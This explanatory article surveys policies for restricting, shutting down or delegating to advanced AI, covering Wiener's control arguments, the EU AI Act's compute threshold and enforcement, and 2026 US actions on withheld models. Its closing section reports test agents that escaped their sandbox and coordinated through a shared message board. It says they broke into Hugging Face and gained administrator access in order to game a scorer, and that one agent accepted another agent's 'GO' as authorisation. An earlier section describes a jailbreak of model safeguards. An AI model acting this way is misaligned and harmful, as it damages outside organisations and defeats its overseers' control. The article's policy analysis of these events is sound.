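# Restricting, shutting down or handing control to advanced AI

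## What restriction, shutdown and delegation mean

Restriction, shutdown and delegation are three policies that governments and companies can adopt towards advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Restriction lets people build and use advanced AI, but limits how developers train it, when they release it, who gets access to it or how fast they develop it. Shutdown means either halting the development of a whole class of AI or switching off a system that is already running. Delegation means giving an AI system authority to decide or act on matters that people used to decide. Delegation is called handover when it goes so far that people could no longer check or reverse the systems' decisions.

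Restriction, shutdown and delegation are different answers to the question of who should decide when a machine may decide better or faster than people. Under restriction, people keep deciding, and they limit what the machine does so that they still can. Under shutdown, people also keep deciding, but without the machine. Under delegation, the machine decides. The question would hardly come up if AI were always slower and worse than people, since nobody would want to delegate to it.

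Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write code, summarise a contract and plan a journey, whereas a chess program only plays chess. Because the most capable models change over time, a law about frontier models has to say how to recognise one. Lawmakers often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Compute is easy to count, but it is only a proxy for what lawmakers care about, the model's capabilities. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, describes an earlier threshold of this kind. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a speed of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved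 so quickly that officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade.

### Turing and Wiener

People wrote about machines taking control long before advanced AI existed. Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, raised the possibility in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and at some stage to take control, and he compared this to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, points out that the machines in *Erewhon* never take control. The Erewhonians had destroyed their advanced machinery as a precaution, which makes the novel an early story about shutdown.

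Turing predicted that machines would take control but said little about how. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), proposed a mechanism in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He started with a checkers program that kept a record of past games and stopped from time to time to adjust the weights it gave to such things as pieces lost and freedom of movement. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

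Wiener granted that people can probably come to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might do so too late. If the machine finishes its task before anyone understands what it is doing, criticism can't help. He saw control as feedback, in which a person watches, compares and corrects. If any of these steps fails, the person can lose control. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls because he gets no signal of where his limbs are. Likewise, an operator can have a working off switch and not know in time that he should press it.

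Wiener therefore concluded that anyone who starts a machine he cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One can read the three stances as responses to this difficulty, though he did not set them out himself. People can limit what the machine does, or how fast, to give themselves time to intervene. They can choose not to start it, so that no intervention is needed. Or, if its purpose really is right, they can let it run. Wiener doubted this last option. He observed that slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together.

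Alignment, the modern term for getting an AI system's purpose right, means making the system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers and users may want different things from each other and from the public. An AI system that decides welfare claims could be perfectly aligned with the company that built it but badly misaligned with the claimants.

### What each stance covers

Restriction can apply at any stage of a model's life, but a limit on release has to come before the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because afterwards anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. For systems already in use, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment supported by experts whom more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated, lists three features of the setting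 that affect the danger: how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources and channels the AI can reach, and which actions it has permission to take. Someone who lets an AI agent move money without asking has delegated that task to it, and can restrict the agent by withdrawing the permission.

Halting a line of AI development and switching off a running system require different powers. Governments can halt development only if they find and stop the people who might continue it, in every country that has the chips. An operator who wants to switch off a system needs a working switch, knowledge of when to use it, and the willingness to accept the consequences. Either kind of shutdown can succeed without the other. A treaty might end all training of new models but leave a dangerous one in service, or an operator might turn off a dangerous model while a rival trains its successor. Whether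 a measure counts as a shutdown or a restriction also depends on how broadly the class of AI is defined. A ban on superintelligence alone shuts down that line of work, but it only restricts AI as a whole, because everything short of superintelligence stays legal.

Delegation comes in degrees. A bank can use a program to advise a loan officer by scoring applications, and leave the decision to the officer. It can let the program decide but require the officer to approve each decision before it takes effect, which engineers call having a human in the loop. Or it can let the program refuse loans by itself. In practice, the second arrangement can become the third without anyone choosing it, because an officer who has to approve hundreds of refusals an hour will stop reading them.

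How freely a system may interpret its orders is separate from who approves its decisions. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, discuss a scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At one end, the system follows orders literally. Further along, it applies common sense, then works out what the speaker probably wants. At the far end, it acts without orders on what it believes people would approve of. Literal obedience is dangerous, as in the fairy tales Wiener cited earlier, in which a wish comes true exactly as worded. But each step away from it makes the system harder to predict. Yampolskiy counts full delegation as a loss of control. That description fits handover better than it fits the bank's loan program, because an officer can still look up and undo the program's decisions.

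### Loss of control

Loss of control is a state in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain it. Bengio and colleagues describe it as having "no clear path to regaining control", which leaves slightly more room for a recovery with heavy losses. Loss of control can be active or passive. In active loss of control, AI systems evade or resist the people who oversee them. In passive loss of control, organisations come to rely on AI for so many decisions, and such complicated ones, that oversight stops being practical, even without the systems resisting. This can happen without anyone voting to hand over control, and the off switches may all still work.

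*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticizes writers on the subject for seldom defining control, and argues that people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. If faulty AI agents jammed a country's payment system, neither people nor the agents would control it. This matters for policy because precautions against a scheming AI would do little against such a failure.

Alignment and control are different protections, and the stances depend on them to different degrees. A perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, as Uuk and colleagues note, but people might also control a misaligned one if their safeguards were good enough. Restriction relies mostly on safeguards, so it can work despite some doubt about a model's aims. Delegation without human approval leaves little room for such doubt, because it removes the person who would have caught a mistake.

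### Two senses of dependence

People who say that AI depends on humans may mean either of two things, which are easy to confuse.

The first is AI's need for people to provide labour, money, electricity, chips and repair. A dishwasher, for example, runs only as long as somebody loads it, pays for the power and replaces the pump. The second is that what people want or need determines an AI system's goals. A car's navigation system, for example, has no destination until the driver enters one, and the route changes when she changes her mind.

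A system can depend on people without sharing their goals, as an example of Wiener's shows. The owner of an automated bottle factory programs it for maximum output. It goes on making bottles until the unsold stock bankrupts him, because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped. The factory needed people for everything, from its electricity to its customers' money, but this dependence did not keep its goal in line with what the owner wanted. Conversely, a system that ran its own power stations and repaired its own hardware could conceivably still aim at what people want.

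An AI's need for people gives them leverage, since whoever supplies its electricity can cut it off. It is less clear how long that leverage would last. Nearly any goal an AI might pursue requires energy and computing hardware, but the AI needs people for these only as long as people supply them. Theories differ on what would happen if people no longer did.

### Where the technology stands in late 2026

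Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, and estimated that AI agents could reliably finish programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. That judgement quickly became outdated as newer systems were tested. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reported in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded half the time at tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, the limit of what METR's tests can reliably measure. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, as METR described in August.

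Long tasks and break-ins are still some way from a permanent loss of control, and research on such a loss is limited. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation, and graded the evidence "weakly plausible", which is not an estimate of probability. The studies covered models up to mid-2025, and none gave strong grounds for expecting its laboratory results to hold in real use. They add that, for the most dangerous properties, responsible researchers may never be able to run a test realistic enough to be conclusive. If so, a government that waits for conclusive proof before imposing restrictions will in effect never impose them.

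Two further terms concern systems that do not exist yet. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers mean AI beyond the brightest individuals, others mean AI beyond all of humanity combined, and the US government now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, as in its White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. This loose usage has legal consequences because courts in many countries give a statute's terms their ordinary meaning, even if experts meant something else. Recursive self-improvement is AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. It would make Wiener's problem of speed much worse, because the pace of human researchers would no longer limit progress, and the people overseeing a system might still be studying it when its successor arrived.

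### Stances and forecasts

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) divides expert opinion differently. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity will lose control of superintelligence and either die out or permanently lose its power. Under the replacement doctrine, AI will take over a large share of human work but leave the basic economic and political order in place.

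These forecasts do not settle the choice between restriction, shutdown and delegation. Someone who expects extinction will probably favour shutdown. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month moratorium on AI experiments, which never happened. But most people in that camp expect disaster because they think superintelligence will arrive before anyone has solved alignment, and strict limits would also address that fear if they left enough time to solve it. The dominance doctrine can support two policies at once. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to win the race and then offer its rivals a non-proliferation deal, which would combine rapid development at home with restriction abroad.

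Amadori and colleagues give delegation no doctrine of its own and discuss the transfer of authority to machines as a hazard. Under extinction, they cite Bengio's warning that people may lose control "by gradually handing it over", because organisations that keep humans in charge fall behind those that do not. Under replacement, they worry that nobody will answer for harm caused by an automated decision. Because their classification is based on fears, it has no obvious place for a government that deliberately gives an AI system authority and expects better government as a result.

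The dominance doctrine has no matching stance. It is about which people will command the machine, and takes for granted that some people will. The paper's most useful point is that believers in dominance and believers in extinction agree about how powerful superintelligence would be, and largely about how soon it might come, but disagree about whether its makers will find a way to control it in time. Many experts take no position even on that. The paper cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as a source for the dominance doctrine, as an example of the replacement doctrine, and as someone who puts the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, misuse included, at 10 to 25 per cent. A legislator could not decide which of the three policies to adopt from his forecast alone.

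## The EU AI Act as restriction by law

The European Union has restricted AI by law without settling which of these forecasts is right. Its AI Act, which EU lawmakers agreed in 2024, lets companies build and sell AI models of any size but attaches duties to the most capable ones. These frontier models fall under Chapter V, on general-purpose models, and its duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Other parts of the Act ban a few practices, such as social scoring, and regulate AI in sensitive fields such as hiring.

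### Which models count

Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market (a "provider") must document the model, tell businesses that build on it what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained in guidelines of July 2025, reproduced in PPC Land (2025), that systemic risks are specific to the most advanced models and can have a significant impact on the EU market.

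Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider can contest this by showing from the model's capabilities that it presents no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of outside experts. It must then consider criteria besides compute, including the number of parameters (the model's weights) and the size or quality of the training data.

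A developer can estimate the compute in advance with a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, usually a word or part of one. The model performs about two operations per parameter to predict each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives

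6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

which is 80 per cent above the line. If the developer stopped at 8 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24, just below it. Nothing about the model becomes suddenly dangerous between 8 and 9 trillion tokens, but the law needs a line somewhere, and a developer can see this one coming. Training takes so much planning that the Act's recitals expect providers to know beforehand that they will cross it, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out.

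### What the threshold misses

Pinsent Masons also discuss how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, changes the relevance of the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. V3 competed with the best models of its time, which shows that a capable model can fall below a FLOP threshold, as a weak one would, if it is efficient enough.

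The formula covers only the first and usually longest phase of training. Developers then train a model further, for example by rewarding it for correct solutions to programming problems. Under the Act's recitals, the compute used for this later training and for generating artificial training data also counts towards the total, as long as it is used before release. A developer who relied on the formula alone could exceed the legal threshold without noticing.

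Compute used to run the model after training does not count toward the threshold. Our 200-billion-parameter model needs about 4 × 10^11 operations for each token it produces. If it reasons for a million tokens before answering, rather than a thousand, it uses a thousand times as much compute and can often solve harder problems, but its legal status stays the same. Running many copies at once doesn't change its status either. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and the training compute behind them would have been the same if there had been only one. The threshold therefore leaves out factors that also affect the danger, namely how much computing power, how many tools and how many copies the operator adds.

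### Duties, the Code and penalties

Article 55 sets out further duties for models with systemic risk, which Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises. Providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers look for weaknesses and ways to misuse it. They must also assess and reduce the risks, document serious incidents and report them to the authorities, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack. These duties also apply to models published under an open licence.

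The Act gives little detail on how to evaluate a model well. Independent experts filled in some of this detail in a Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code or by other means. The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. It calls for each of them to write a framework setting out which risks it will accept and what it will do when a model approaches those limits. The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral.

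The Commission could not punish anyone under Chapter V for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to correct a fault or reduce a risk (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines under Article 101 go up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so a company with an annual turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million euros.

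### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces Chapter V, sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. According to Mondaq, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Most of the early requests therefore probably concerned copyright and transparency.

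The AI Office soon gave more of its attention to the summer's incidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations. According to a Euronews report that Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) relays without verifying, both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November it sent both companies more specific questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a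 questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

The Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not fined anyone under Chapter V or forced a model off the market.

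It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that this exemption leaves Europeans unprotected. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replies that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports both views. Bloomberg's sources suggest instead treating an escape as a failure of the risk assessment that the developer was required to do during its internal research.

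The Act's drafters tied most duties to the moment when a company offers a product for sale, as Europe does for toys and lifts. This assumes that a product still in the laboratory can't hurt people outside it. That is true of a toy, but an AI agent with an internet connection can attack a company that has no part in the test. If the MEPs are right about the exemption, the Act restricts release but not the earlier stage, when the worst incidents of 2026 began.

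### Who should have to prove what

The argument for putting these duties on developers is that other people bear much of the risk. Hugging Face was not a party to OpenAI's test and had no say in how OpenAI ran it. A developer that keeps the profits from a powerful model while strangers suffer part of the damage will tend to take bigger risks than those strangers would accept. Courts could correct some of this by making developers pay for the damage afterwards. But the EU shelved its plan for AI liability rules, and no company could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed millions.

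Evidence of danger also tends to come late, and a regulator who has to prove that a model is dangerous may get the proof only from an accident. The developer can test the model before anyone else has access, and it holds the records of what the model did. Supporters of restriction conclude that the developer, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof on whether the risk is acceptable.

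*Taking control* (Miotti 2025) is an early statement of this view. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group Control AI, first wrote the paper with Akash Wasil for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. They objected to the voluntary policies under which companies such as Anthropic promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards as they found them. They argued that these policies treat a model as safe until somebody shows otherwise, and that a company could drop its commitments if it judged a competitor to be dangerous enough. They wanted AI above a certain scale to follow the same rule as nuclear power, where an operator has to demonstrate safety before it starts. They also wanted a global cap at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, above which only an international institution could train models.

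Miotti and Wasil's criticism of the tests makes their own proposal harder to carry out. They point out that nobody has a complete list of dangerous scenarios, or reliable tests for all dangerous abilities. If so, a developer can't produce convincing evidence of safety either. A nuclear operator can estimate how often a pump fails because engineers have watched thousands of pumps, but there is no such record for a new model. A strict burden of proof would therefore, in practice, shut down development above the threshold until the science improved. Miotti and Wasil would not mind this much, since they want a moratorium on the largest models anyway. A government that only wants to restrict AI has to accept weaker evidence and be clear about how weak it is.

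The EU adopted much weaker rules than some had asked for. Under Chapter V, developers don't need a licence. They assess their own models, document the results and can release the models without waiting for the Commission's approval. They carry a real burden of proof only if they want to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. After that, it is mostly up to the Commission to find any problems.

### Objections

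One complaint about the threshold is that it will become outdated, as the American export limit on fast computers did in the 1990s. As chips get cheaper, ordinary models will cross 10^25 FLOP and their makers will face duties meant for frontier models, while better training methods may let dangerous models stay below the threshold. The drafters foresaw both problems. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold as technology changes, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10^25 as an initial figure meant to capture the most advanced models of the day. Amending the threshold should work fairly well for ordinary models, because their makers have good reason to ask for relief. It is less useful for efficient, dangerous models, because developers are unlikely to volunteer for extra duties and the Commission has to identify those models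 itself.

Another objection is that regulation favours incumbents, since a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and evaluators over more revenue than a small one. The threshold mostly answers this, because a start-up that can't afford a compliance team couldn't afford to train a model above it. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for two dollars an hour, the training run in our example would take 12.5 million chip-hours and cost 25 million dollars, before salaries, data and failed experiments. The objection is stronger for companies just above the threshold, such as Mistral, which must do the same evaluations as Google with far less money. It would also become stronger if the cost of reaching the threshold fell and the Commission left the threshold unchanged.

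The Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever they are based, and some of the requests for information went to Chinese companies. Access to a large and rich market is a good reason to comply, but it gives the Commission little power over a developer that keeps its best model out of Europe or uses it only internally. A legal right to evaluate a model also doesn't guarantee timely access. After US export control orders, the EU had to wait months before it could test Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission seems to accept that the Act can't solve this alone. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the Commission is again pressing for a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Some campaigners want such an agreement to include limits on compute.

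The objection that paperwork does not ensure safety is harder to answer. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code of Practice, but their agents still attacked other organisations. An open letter to EU leaders, also summarised by Uuk, objects that the most demanding duties rest on the providers' own declarations. It asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them, including how much compute a developer used and how its model did in tests. The EU would need to hire people who can do this. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A report by the Swiss group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

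Defenders of the Act can reply that inspectors need documents to know what to inspect. The Commission can also hold a developer to the safeguards it has written down, and a false statement can itself lead to a fine. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may know where a developer's practice differs from its documents. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on inspections that had barely begun by the end of 2026. When the Commission learns of incidents from the newspaper, its reporting system is not yet providing the information it needs to restrict anything.

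### State laws in the United States

Three American states have written laws with similar aims but weaker powers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That is ten times the EU's threshold, and the model in our example would fall well below it. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, while a large developer could owe the EU hundreds of millions. California also has no equivalent of the Commission's power to evaluate a model or have it withdrawn.

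However, the Californian law is clearer than the European one on internal use. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so delaying release doesn't avoid the duty. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028, which could partly address the complaint about self-declarations, provided the auditors examine the models as well as the documents. Congress could override all three state laws.

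### Human oversight under Article 14

Chapter V regulates models, while another part of the Act regulates uses of AI in fields where a mistake can badly harm someone. Its Article 14, the Act's most direct statement about human control, requires companies that build "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too readily, overrule its decisions and stop it. In 2026, lawmakers postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for systems used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and several other areas, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

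A bank's loan program is therefore the kind of system that Article 14 covers. The company that builds it defines its purpose, and the bank puts it to use. Article 14 is based on the assumption that the program serves whatever purpose its makers and the bank have given it, and that this purpose can conflict with the applicant's rights. It relies on a person to notice such conflicts, rather than on the program to protect the applicant's interests.

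That places a lot of trust in the person. The loan officer works for the bank, which probably bought the program to save her time. Overruling it often costs her employer money, and if she never does, the bank can still point to her as its human overseer. The Act requires the bank to assign oversight to someone with the training and authority for it, but it can't make her side with the applicant.

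Article 14 also assumes that the program has no aims that would lead it to resist the person overseeing it. This is a safe assumption for a program that scores loan applications, but less safe for an agent that breaks out of its test environment. Article 14 does not apply to that agent, because a frontier model under test has not yet been put into service as a high-risk system.

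## Withheld models and paused training in 2026

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, but in 2026 American AI companies and the US government restricted several frontier models, each time because of something specific the models could do or had already done. Most of the concerns were about hacking.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not put it on general sale. It published a 244-page model card, a document describing the model's abilities and test results. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a model card for a model it wasn't selling.

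Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes Mythos's skill at hacking to its general skill at programming. A model that understands complex software well enough to modify it can also find its weak points. Mythos had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are security flaws unknown to the software's makers. The ability is hard to remove because a developer can't easily train a model to repair software without also teaching it how software breaks.

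Such a model helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. If defenders find and fix a flaw, attackers who later get the same model can't use that flaw against anyone who has installed the fix. Anthropic therefore gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

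This plan works only while attackers have nothing comparable, and only for organisations that install the fixes in time. It also let Anthropic, a private company, decide who would be protected first without needing anyone's approval. A small hospital with old computers could only hope that its software supplier was on Anthropic's list. The head start lasted less than three months before Anthropic released a public model of the same class (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

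### The June executive order

By then the US government had begun to set up a review of its own. President Donald Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but called off the signing. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as not wanting to do anything "to get in the way of" America's lead in AI. The draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

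*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, sets out a three-step procedure. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access before other partners get it, and choose those partners together with the officials.

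Unlike the EU's compute threshold, the NSA's depends on what a model can do, so an efficient model like DeepSeek's V3 isn't exempt merely because it took little compute to train. But the NSA's tests are classified, so developers can't know in advance whether their models will qualify, and outsiders can't check whether the threshold is sensible. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

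Every step is voluntary. The order gives officials no power to delay a release because of what they find, and it expressly rules out using this procedure to create a mandatory licence. A developer might still take part to learn about dangers it had missed, or to stay on good terms with a large customer.

### The export controls on Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Some of these are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the answer when a request looks like preparation for a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

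Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a government directive under export control law. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

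The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. It later reported that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If that is correct, removing access to Fable 5 did little to reduce attackers' capabilities.

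This account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back, but it is unusually easy to check because anyone with the Amazon report could try the other models. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. According to Anthropic, the directive gave no details of the government's concern.

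The officials still had some reason to act before they had proof. They had learned of a flaw in the safeguards of a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, and they couldn't determine over a weekend how much it exposed. If it had given users access to everything Mythos 5 could do, proof would have come only once attacks had begun. At the end of June, John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, and someone who takes that comparison seriously will accept quite a few false alarms.

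But a government can't act on every warning either. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, the prompts that get around safeguards. If so, a rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall would halt new releases across the industry. The government had to decide how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall, and in June it had no published standard for deciding. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work an attacker needs to use it and how easily someone could discover it. If Anthropic's account of the facts is right, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first criterion.

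The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the terms, which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave in a letter. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company did not meet these commitments.

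OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, complained that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". Some European lawmakers called the US government's power over the models a "kill switch", because their citizens had lost access without any European authority having a say. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The review that Trump had called voluntary remained so, but the government had shown that it could act against a company without it.

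### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The officials who restricted Fable 5 were worried about people misusing a model. In July, a group of AI agents carried out an attack that nobody had asked for.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck left notes for one another in an internal service they all used, and they reached the internet through the same service.

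OpenAI invited outsiders to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on the six days the three investigators worked at the company for METR. Two were METR staff and the third was on loan from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

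Within four hours of the new message board's first post, the agents had a way to work out the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would reject codes obtained by cheating. In the agents' recorded reasoning, the most common reason for joining the attack on another company was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for shared infrastructure and credentials. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents already had the answers they needed and the attack was unnecessary.

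This resembles Wiener's example of the bottle factory, with a test score in place of bottles. OpenAI wanted to know how good its models were at hacking. Training had rewarded high scores, including some that agents got by cheating, and the agents pursued the score at the expense of what it was supposed to measure. Impossible tasks made this worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If agents could have reported a task as impossible and stopped, they would have had much less reason to look for help outside.

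Some agents refused, including one that noted the others were breaking into Hugging Face, called it unethical and stayed out. Another had similar doubts about running code there until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation. Human approval is a common safeguard against rash decisions by agents, but this agent accepted approval from another agent that had no authority to give it.

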